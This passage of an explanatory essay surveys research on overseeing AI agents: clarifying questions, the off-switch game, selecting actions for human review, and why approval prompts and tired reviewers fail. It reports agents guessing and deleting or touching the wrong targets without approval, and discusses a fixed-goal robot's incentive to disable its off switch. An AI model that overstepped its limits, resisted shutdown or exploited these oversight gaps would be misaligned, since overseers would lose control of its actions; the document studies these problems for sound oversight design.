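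People seem to make a similar tradeoff when they talk to each other. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models human clarification questions using expected regret, which weighs uncertainty about what someone wants against the downside of asking.

### Choosing among questions

Few developers could list the losses for an open-ended task, so many methods for choosing among questions consider only how much the answer would reveal about the user's goal. A question's expected information gain is the entropy (uncertainty in bits) about that goal before the question is asked, minus the average entropy after the answer.

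Suppose "old" has four equally likely meanings: unused for 30 days, unused for 90 days, login expired, or created before the last redesign. That is 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking whether "old" depends on when a file was last used splits the meanings two and two, so either answer removes 1 bit. Asking whether it means "login expired" removes only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is "no" three times in four, which leaves three meanings.

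Information gain ignores how serious mistakes are. In the table above, a full answer removes 0.72 bits at both 20% and 80%, but it is worth four times as much at 80%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to measuring the value of a question. The researchers measured how much each type of missing information affected success on software tasks, then used the results to train a model to ask better questions.

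In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They used a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, in which a language model plays the customer. After each of the agent's tool calls, the small model either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

Computing the expected gain over every possible goal and answer would take too long, so the training uses a substitute. The researchers know the customer's true goal, G, and reward a question according to how much more probable the answer makes G in the model's own estimate:

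reward = (1/n) · [log P(G | conversation, question, answer) − log P(G | conversation)]

Here n is the length of the goal in tokens. A question that makes the true goal look less likely earns a negative reward, which is worse than the zero for asking nothing. The simulated customer reveals details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by asking anything.

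Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%. When Deng and colleagues allowed more questions, success improved at first and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to clutter in the conversation.

The researchers also tested one agent with full instructions from the start. It succeeded on 18% of tasks, compared with 15.4% with vague instructions and 17.8% with the trained questioner. The questions thus made up for nearly all of the drop from vague instructions, but most of the agent's failures had some other cause. Training the questioner also requires tasks with a known goal, and real users rarely write their goals down.

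### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested separately whether agents notice missing information and whether they can use it once they have it. They took 500 real bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard coding test, and had GPT-4o cut each to a vague summary. An agent received the full report, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user who answered questions from the full report.

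When the prompt required the models to ask questions, every model fixed more bugs than it did with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54% of its own. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked. The researchers then mixed full reports with summaries and made questions optional, with three levels of encouragement to ask.

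| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked needlessly about a full report | Failed to ask about a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Moderate | 95% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

About half of the reports in this test were vague. If only one request in ten lacked something important, Sonnet 3.5 would ask 91 useful questions and 216 needless ones per 1,000 requests, at the rates measured here. Sonnet 4, when strongly encouraged to ask, would ask 82 useful questions and 27 needless ones. With a neutral prompt, it would fail to ask about almost half of the vague requests, so changing one sentence of the prompt may change how often the agent guesses.

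The two Sonnet models read the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder put about six questions to the user, while Sonnet 4 put four. These models are all old now, and the simulated user was probably more patient than a real one. The summaries were also vaguer than most vague reports from real people, which tend to include some code or an error message.

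*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a way to separate unclear requests from difficult actions. At every step, agents gave one number for their confidence in the action and another for how much the request left open. An agent had to ask for clarification if its number for the request reached 0.5. Five models each attempted 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 100 in a simulated online shop. Half of the tasks had details removed.

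Matsnev scores the agents by F1, a combination of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Replacing a single confidence figure with the two figures raised average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 in the household and from 0.18 to 0.46 in the shop. The improvement is large, but an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67 when half of the tasks are vague. Accuracy is more informative here, since asking every time would give only 50%. The agents with two figures were right about whether to ask in 68% of household tasks and 49% of shop tasks, so in the shop they did no better than chance.

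Reporting more figures may also distract agents from the task. Across all of Matsnev's tests, average success fell from 28.6% when agents reported one figure to 27.0% when they reported two. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and very little on what to do.

A separate agent could judge whether to stop and ask. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built a system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. On vague versions of SWE-Bench Verified issues, it solved 69.4%, while a single agent solved 61.2%. An agent given the complete issues solved 70.8%, according to a summary of the paper, so the separate detector nearly made up for the missing information. The system also asked more often about hard issues than about easy ones.

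Results from Scale AI are much less encouraging. On its HiL-Bench test, agents with complete information solved 80–90% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Agents with partial information and a tool for asking a person reached only about 30%. The tasks may partly explain the weaker results. In SWE-Bench, an agent can often work out a missing detail from the code or remember it from training, whereas HiL-Bench tests whether an agent recognises that it lacks the information it needs.

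Letting a system ask questions freely can also move work back to the user. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's written brief into settings for software that designs the shape of a part. Letting the agents ask questions corrected all six of their remaining misreadings, but they also asked 45 questions that the briefs already answered. The researchers then let the agents ask only about points they had marked as assumptions. The needless questions stopped, but three correct results were lost because the agents didn't ask about assumptions they had marked.

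*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the harm that a wrong guess would do, which none of the tests above did. It covered 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, with 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Five combinations of model and harness ran all 2,208 instructions without anyone approving their actions.

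When the agents acted, they touched the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 56–68% of runs, depending on the combination. How precisely the instruction named the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were safe, compared with 9% for the vaguest wording. The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the potential damage hardly affected whether they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% where it would spread. An agent that followed the calculation for the folder would ask more often as the potential damage rose.

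Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about ("which branch?"), while danger alone does not. Codex-5.1-mini also asked more often in OpenAI's own harness (32% of runs) than in another (11%), perhaps because OpenAI's harness makes asking easier. The agents ran on fairly small models, and only the wording of the instruction indicated the danger, so stronger models or more visible warnings might give a different result.

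### What happens in real sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupt each other in ordinary use. The main unit is a turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

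Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the blog of Cosmic, a software company, which summarises Anthropic's study. Anthropic grouped the reasons for stopping from 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, and the table gives the most common ones.

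| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
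| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were explicitly to clarify a vague request, although offering a choice between approaches can also clarify one. In 11% of the stops, it asked for permission. Users supplied context or corrections in almost a third of their interruptions, and in some of those cases Claude Code could presumably have asked for what it lacked.

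Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching for trouble. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one.

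The paper gives other possible explanations. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. There may be a selection effect too, since people who distrusted the agent were less likely to reach 750 sessions. The figures describe an earlier version of the product, because Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, and in that mode a monitor replaces most approval prompts.

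Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, the researchers could see only individual tool calls. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

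That classifier was Claude itself, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the sessions to check its work. The data come from one company and mostly from programming, where users can test the results more easily than in law or medicine. The researchers add that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, which has the agent propose a plan first, may affect the counts. They also couldn't observe what would have happened without a given question, so the figures don't measure how many questions were worth asking.

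### The off-switch argument

Claude Code asks partly because Anthropic trains it to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a system could also have its own reason to let people decide, as long as it is unsure what they want. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also ask permission by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

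The argument has four main premises:

1. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human.
2. The robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm.
3. The robot's probabilities are a sound guide to what the human wants.
4. The human allows the action if it would help and stops it if it would harm.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (9 minus 5). If the robot waits, the human prevents the harm and keeps the benefit, so waiting is worth 9. In general, waiting is worth the average of U, the action's value, with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never less than the value of acting at once (the average of U) or doing nothing (0), and it is strictly more than both whenever the robot gives some probability to both help and harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem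 that free information never has negative expected value, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

The argument assumes the premise about the robot's aim, but designers would have to make it true. A robot with a fixed goal of its own has a reason to disable the switch if the human might press it at the wrong time. The game also has no penalty for waiting, whereas the clean-up agent incurs a penalty of 2 for asking a question and should sometimes go ahead without asking.

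People also make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, waiting in the example is worth 6.2, still more than the 4 from acting. If the human is wrong more than 36% of the time, the robot does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. In their own model of human error, people go wrong mainly when little is at stake, which favors waiting more than a fixed error rate does. But a tired reviewer may approve a disastrous command as readily as a harmless one.

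The robot's probabilities may also be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes that the human and the robot share the same starting probabilities, and acknowledges that this is unlikely in real applications. If waiting loses nothing and the human never errs, a bad estimate does no damage, because waiting is never worse than acting. If waiting does lose something, a bad estimate can do a lot of damage. Suppose the clean-up agent puts the chance that the developer wants everything deleted at 99%, when the true chance is 50%. It deletes everything because it calculates an expected loss of 1, but the true expected loss is 50. Asking would have meant a loss of 2.

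The robot may also lose its uncertainty as it learns. In the example, a robot that is 90% sure its action helps will wait for a human who errs up to 36% of the time. At 99%, it will wait only if the human errs no more than about 5% of the time, and at 99.9%, no more than about 0.5%. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to wait but becomes too inefficient to be useful.

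A robot that knows what people want arguably has less need of an off switch, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that even such a robot may lack a fact that the human has. A robot that is certain but mistaken is a more serious problem, because it assigns no value to a veto when people need one. The developer can guard against this by denying the agent permission to delete the session files, since that limit holds however sure the agent is.

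## Choosing which cases a person checks

Even an agent that asks good questions does more work than anyone can check. Suppose the developer's agents take 10,000 actions a week, and the developer has time to examine 50 of those actions properly. Which 50 to pick depends on what the checks are for.

To improve the agent, the developer should check actions where a correction would teach it the most. To find out how often it fails, the developer needs a sample that represents the whole week. To prevent damage, the developer should check actions where a review is likely to stop something serious before it happens. A single selection rarely serves all three purposes well. Fifty strange borderline cases may be excellent training material, but the error rate among them would be much higher than the agent's overall error rate.

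### Active learning

Active learning means choosing which cases people label so that each label improves the model as much as possible. A label is a verdict on a case, such as "safe to delete". Developers first train a model on a few labelled cases and run it on a large pool of unlabelled ones. They then use a selection rule to pick a batch from the pool, have people label it, and retrain the model with the new labels. They repeat this until the budget runs out or further labels stop improving the model.

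The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. For a yes-or-no question, that means a probability close to 50%. But some cases stay near 50% however much the model is trained, and labels for those are largely wasted. Selecting by committee disagreement avoids many of these cases. Developers train several models on the same labels, with different random starting points, and pick the cases where the models' predictions differ most.

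Say every model in the committee gives a comment a 50% chance of being hateful. Uncertainty sampling would pick this comment, but the models agree that it could go either way, so its label will probably teach them little. If half of the models say 5% and the other half 95%, the average is again 50%, but now a label would show which half is wrong. Expected information gain, which can also rank questions about a user's goal, puts a number on the difference:

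gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each model's prediction

The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the comment to which every model assigns a probability of 50%, and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the comment on which the models disagree.

A rule that scores cases one at a time may fill a batch with near-copies. If the clean-up agent is unsure about one backup file, it is probably unsure about the 49 others with similar names. Diversity rules reduce this repetition by choosing cases that lie far apart in the model's internal representation.

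Choosing cases by committee disagreement had mixed results in an early use of human feedback, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained an ensemble of models to predict which clip a person would prefer. They then asked people about the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and said that ideally they would choose each question by the expected value of its answer.

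Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found that no selection rule reliably beat random selection in a very different task, with either human or AI labels. They trained small classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German parties. Each classifier started with 30 labelled comments and gained 50 more in each of ten rounds. Two rules favoured comments the classifier was uncertain about, one of them using expected information gain, and two favoured diverse comments. The researchers tested the rules on four base models, with ten random starts for each. The rules may have had no reliable advantage because an AI filter had already cut the pool from 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that seemed to concern immigration, which left few irrelevant comments to avoid.

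Cheap AI labels may also make selection unnecessary. In the same study, GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool for $28, while human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on the human labels when tested on comments that several people had labelled. But this held only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the human labellers, which were whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The advantage disappeared when GPT-5.2 answered a single overall question instead.

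The other AI labellers flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition as hostile. Hakimi and colleagues could detect this error only because they had human labels to compare against. When AI can label training data this cheaply, a person's labels may be more useful for testing than for training. Human labels aren't a perfect standard, though, since the human labellers agreed only moderately about which comments were hostile.

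### When the model's own confidence misleads

Selecting cases by uncertainty also misses confident errors. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied such errors in models that learn mathematics partly from their own answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. This helps at first, but where the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model more confident in it, and performance eventually collapses.

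The researchers then supplied the true answers to 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing those problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen3 models of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

| How the researchers chose problems for true answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true answers | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| At random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
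| By how divided the model's answers were | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| By the average probability of its responses | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| By CARE, the researchers' method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers to every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing cases by the model's uncertainty did about as well as choosing them at random, and neither was clearly better than supplying no true answers.

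CARE tries to predict how much knowing the true answer to each question would change what the model learns. Suppose five of eight attempts at a question give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. Training on the majority answer rewards the five and penalises the rest. If 12 is right, the true answer changes nothing. If every attempt is wrong, the true answer removes these rewards and penalties. If 15 is right, the five attempts lose their reward, and the two that gave 15 are rewarded instead of penalised. Wang and colleagues measure the change by the distance between the training signals based on the majority answer and those based on the true answer. The distance is about 5.3 when 15 is right and about 2.8 when every attempt is wrong.

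Calculating that distance requires the true answer, so CARE estimates it with two small classifiers. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right, using features such as how the answers are split and how long they are. When the majority answer is doubtful, the second predicts how large the correction would be. CARE requests true answers for the problems with the largest predicted corrections and drops the other doubtful problems from training.

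Part of CARE's lead over the simpler rules comes from discarding bad data. The simpler rules kept training on wrong majority answers, and they did better when the researchers removed all the problems without true answers. How CARE chose among the doubtful problems also mattered, because a version that chose at random did worse than the full method.

### Choosing decisions within a run

An expert who reads a whole trace may waste most of the effort, since one or two decisions can cause a 17-step run to fail. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) looks for those decisions by running an agent eight times on the same task. It finds points where several runs reached the same state and then took different actions, and measures how well the action predicts the run's outcome.

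Suppose all eight runs of the clean-up agent reach the same folder listing. Four of them read the website's settings next, and four start deleting. If all eight leave the same files on the server, the choice made no difference, and the score is 0 bits. If the runs that read the settings keep the active sessions and the others delete them, the score is 1 bit. A rule that considered only how divided the runs were would give 1 bit in both cases. The score is the mutual information between the action A and the outcome O:

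I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here H(O) is the entropy of the outcomes, and H(O | A) is the average entropy that remains once the action is known. Computing the score doesn't require knowing which outcome is right, so the method can find important decisions even when all eight runs fail, as long as they fail in different ways.

An expert then reads the highest-scoring decisions from many tasks and writes a rule of two to four lines, with a description of the mistake it prevents. When the agent fails a task, its model checks the trace for that mistake. If the mistake is there, the agent tries again with the rule in its instructions.

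The researchers tested this on database queries, crafting puzzles, shell commands and customer service, with four small or mid-sized models. Success rates rose in all 16 combinations of task and model, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round of expert advice and 11.7 points in the best of ten rounds. Claude Opus acted as the expert, so the cost and quality of human advice remain untested. Some of the gain may also come simply from giving the agent a second attempt. The agent got that attempt only after the benchmark's checker had found a failure, and many real tasks have no such checker.

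It is less clear how much the choice of decisions contributed. In one set of tests, choosing decisions by mutual information led to a gain of 12.5 points, compared with 8.2 for choosing at random and 6.8 for choosing those on which the runs were most divided. Under the final protocol, however, Liu and colleagues could not distinguish the gains from the different selection methods after one round. Most of the benefit in training may come from having an expert write a rule at all.

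The score was more useful for deciding which tasks to send to the expert while the agent was working. Used alone or with the learned rule, it beat the other ways of choosing in 15 of the 16 combinations. But the score is zero for a mistake that all eight runs make. The method also ignores any action that only one run took, and an action the agent takes in a tenth of its runs has only a 19% chance of appearing in at least two of the eight.

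### Estimating how often a system fails

Cases that teach the agent well don't show how often it fails. A random sample does: if 3 of 50 randomly chosen outputs are wrong, the estimated failure rate is 6%. The developer may want to check doubtful outputs more often and still get an unbiased estimate. This is possible if the selection uses known probabilities. The inverse-probability estimator is

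estimate = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the checked outputs and N is the total number of outputs. For each checked output i, yᵢ is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ is the probability that the selection would include it. An error that had a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 errors, because about 19 others like it probably went unchecked.

Suppose the agent is doubtful about 100 of 1,000 outputs. The developer checks a random 50 of those and a random 45 of the other 900, and finds 20 errors in the first sample and 1 in the second. Dividing each count by the fraction of outputs checked gives an estimated 20/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 60 errors in all, an error rate of 6%. Dividing the 21 errors found by the 95 checks would give 22%.

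The method fails if some outputs have no chance of selection. A developer who always checks the 50 least confident outputs learns nothing about the other 950, and reweighting can't fix that. The estimate can also depend heavily on a few cases. In this example, one more error among the confident outputs would have raised it from 6% to 8%. Very rare failures require other methods because a sample of this size will usually contain none.

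### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels are the expensive part of such estimates. Prediction-powered inference makes them go further by combining them with AI labels. An AI system labels every case, and people label a random sample of the same cases. The average difference between human and AI labels on that sample then corrects the AI's overall figure:

estimate = average AI label over all cases + average of (human label − AI label) over the sample

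Say a monitor flags 3.4% of 10,000 actions as harmful, and a person checks a random 200 of them. The person finds 10 harmful actions, or 5% of the sample. The monitor flagged 5 of those plus one harmless action, or 3% of the sample. Adding the 2-percentage-point difference to the monitor's 3.4% gives an estimate that 5.4% of all the actions are harmful.

This estimate is also more precise than one from the human labels alone. Its precision depends mainly on the variance of the difference between the human and AI labels, which is about 0.030 here, while the variance of the human labels is about 0.048. The 200 checks give the same precision as roughly 320 checks without the monitor. If the AI labels were poor, the differences could vary more than the human labels, and the estimate would be less precise than one from the human labels alone. A tuned version guards against this by multiplying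 the AI labels by a coefficient, which can go down to 0 if they are useless.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, use the tuned version to divide a budget of human labels among many questions. If all questions are equally important and all labels cost the same, each question should get labels in proportion to the square root of the variance that remains after the AI correction. They tested this on a survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, in which a language model predicted each person's answers from their profile. The remaining variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the hardest question should get about three times as many human labels as the easiest.

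These variances are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them as labels arrive and gives the next label to the question where it could plausibly reduce the error most for its cost. Compared with an equal split, Ye and colleagues needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels in simulations but at most 4.5% fewer in the real survey, so an equal split may be good enough for many teams. The advantage was larger in constructed scenarios where questions also differed in importance and cost, with errors up to 40% lower.

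### Risk and the value of a review

If the aim is to catch failures before they do harm, the obvious method is to check the outputs most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the choice should also depend on whether a reviewer could do anything about the error. They rank answers by

review value = r · c · h / q

where r is the risk that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is how much the error matters and q is the cost of the review. Suppose one answer is 90% likely to overstate the scope of a finding. The researchers give this kind of error a c of 0.09 and an h of 2, so at a cost of 1 the answer's review value is 0.16. Another answer is 60% likely to contain a wrong number, which a reviewer can correct from the table it came from. Here c and h are both 1, so the review value is 0.60, and this answer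 should come first although it is less likely to be wrong.

In the test, 360 of 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims were wrong, and there was time to review 144. Almost all the answers chosen for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk or by review value. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the answers chosen by review value, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk.

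Despite the improvement, choosing cases by review value left worse errors unreviewed, weighted by severity, than choosing them by risk. In one run that the researchers examined in detail, none of the 60 answers with an overstated scope reached the review queue.

Park and colleagues used no human reviewers and assigned the values of c and h to each type of error themselves. Their main measure gives no credit for withholding a bad answer, which makes it a poor fit for agents. A developer who doesn't know which files the agent should have deleted can still refuse the deletion, so an error that is hard to correct may be easy to stop. If a reviewer can block almost any action, c is close to 1 throughout, and the ranking depends on risk, harm and cost.

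Companies also need to choose which conversations to examine when they test a model's safety. OpenAI does this with LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify the data most worth evaluating. A logistic classifier is a simple model that turns an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text, into a probability. It can score a large collection of texts with little compute, so the slower reasoning models presumably process only a smaller part. "Recursively" suggests that the results of each round guide the next, as in active learning. Because a sample chosen for likely problems will contain more of them than ordinary use does, evaluators need to reweight its failure rate to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

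### Why some checks should be random

When a score determines which outputs a person checks, the person never sees errors in outputs that score too low to be checked. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and is confident in 20 that are wrong. Another 20 errors are spread evenly among the 50 outputs it is least confident in. The developer can check 50 outputs, starting with those the agent is least confident in and then choosing at random from the others.

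| Checks of the least confident outputs | Random checks | Low-confidence errors found, on average | Confident errors found, on average | Chance of finding at least one confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 10 | 16 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 | about 64% |

Each random check has a 98% chance of missing the confident errors, so 50 random checks have about a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

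As with the confident deletions earlier, random checks miss most errors. Even if all 50 checks are random, they miss 19 of the 20 confident errors on average. But checking only the least confident outputs finds 20 errors without showing that the agent makes any in the other outputs. Finding a single confident error can reveal a mistaken assumption, such as the wrong meaning of "old", and the developer can then search for every output that relied on it.

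Some of the checks therefore need to be random, though this share can be small if checking continues over time. With 10 random checks in each batch of 50, the chance of finding a confident error is 19% in one batch but about 88% over ten batches with the same error rate. Random checks also give every output a chance of being checked, which the inverse-probability estimator requires.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related danger in systems that learn when to defer. Once such a system relies too much on a confidence level, it stops receiving the labels that would correct it.

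### Planted errors

Choosing the right case achieves little if the reviewer approves it without checking it, and reviewers have less reason to check as systems improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses a paid reviewer who sees an AI system's answer and decides how hard to check it. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so paying for accuracy barely rewards effort.

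In a simple version of Yin and colleagues' model, a reviewer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability e and bears a cost of e²/2. If the reviewer is paid R for each correct answer and the AI's error rate is p, the reviewer does best by choosing an effort of R · p. Getting the reviewer to catch half of the errors takes pay of 50 per correct answer when the error rate is 1%, and 500 when it is 0.1%, although that effort costs the reviewer only 0.125. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that rewards only observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

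Their remedy is to plant errors. In a share ρ of tasks, the employer replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one and pays the reviewer a bonus b for correcting it. If the reviewer gets no other pay for accuracy, their optimal effort is ρ · b, regardless of the AI's own error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 10 is enough to make the reviewer catch half of all errors, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task.

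Planting errors works only if reviewers cannot tell them from real ones. Otherwise, reviewers could correct the planted errors and approve everything else. Employers can alter the AI's answers to resemble its natural mistakes, or reuse old mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but a reliable system makes few of them. The proofs also assume that reviewers weigh pay against effort, so they have little bearing on errors that reviewers miss because they are tired.

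Planted errors can also measure how well people review. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, they catch about 75% of errors of that kind, give or take 13 percentage points. The developer of the clean-up agent could put a few invented requests to delete active sessions among the real requests, provided the harness never runs the invented ones.

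## Approving actions before they run

Checking a sample of an agent's work mostly finds mistakes that have already happened. A permission prompt can prevent mistakes, because the harness waits for the user to approve or reject a command before running it.

### The argument for a human gate

Approval prompts are meant to stop the harmful actions an agent will sometimes choose. The harness runs nothing until a person approves it, and the person is expected to refuse anything harmful. Programmers can guarantee that the harness waits for approval, but the person can be relied on to refuse harmful actions only if they read the request, understand what the action would do, have time to judge it and are free to refuse. If any of these conditions fails, a harmful action can run with a person's approval. If each condition held for 90% of prompts, independently of the others, the person would properly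 check only about 66% of them.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether the conditions hold, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. So researchers have asked people how they handle approval prompts, collected reports of accidents, and planted harmful requests among harmless ones.

### Reading and understanding the request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of those surveyed answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (some people chose more than one answer). One interviewee called careful reading "exhausting", and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. A third of the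 respondents had become less careful over time.

But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are the requests where attention matters most, but the figure is self-reported.

People may also read a request without understanding it. In the same survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, yet 63% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. The prompts often give them little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, and some show only a question such as "Allow this action?"

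*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

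A more useful prompt for the session files would show the developer that the command deletes 380 files, 30 of which visitors used today. But even a clear description may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds, using plain-language descriptions that included the amounts and recipients involved. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

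One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of the actions that went too far. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. This group had fewer prompts and spent longer on each (about 12 seconds, against 8), but still approved 46% of the overreach. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". They then approved most of what the assistant asked about, and blocked only 40% of the overreach overall. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

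All three groups said they felt in control. Some of their approvals were probably sensible, since few people would mind an assistant phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and the money and messages weren't real. But although they could see what each action would do, many apparently didn't compare it with what they had asked for.

### Time, tiredness and lost skill

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the paper that compared five requests a day with five hundred, contains a simulation of how tiredness changes the best use of a reviewer. A guard program scores 125 agent actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

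r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests handled so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onward.

Sending more actions to this reviewer helps at first, because the guard lets fewer dangerous actions through unseen. Beyond some point it does harm, because the reviewer is too tired to notice the dangerous ones. The table gives the results from *Oversight Has a Capacity* for three reviewers.

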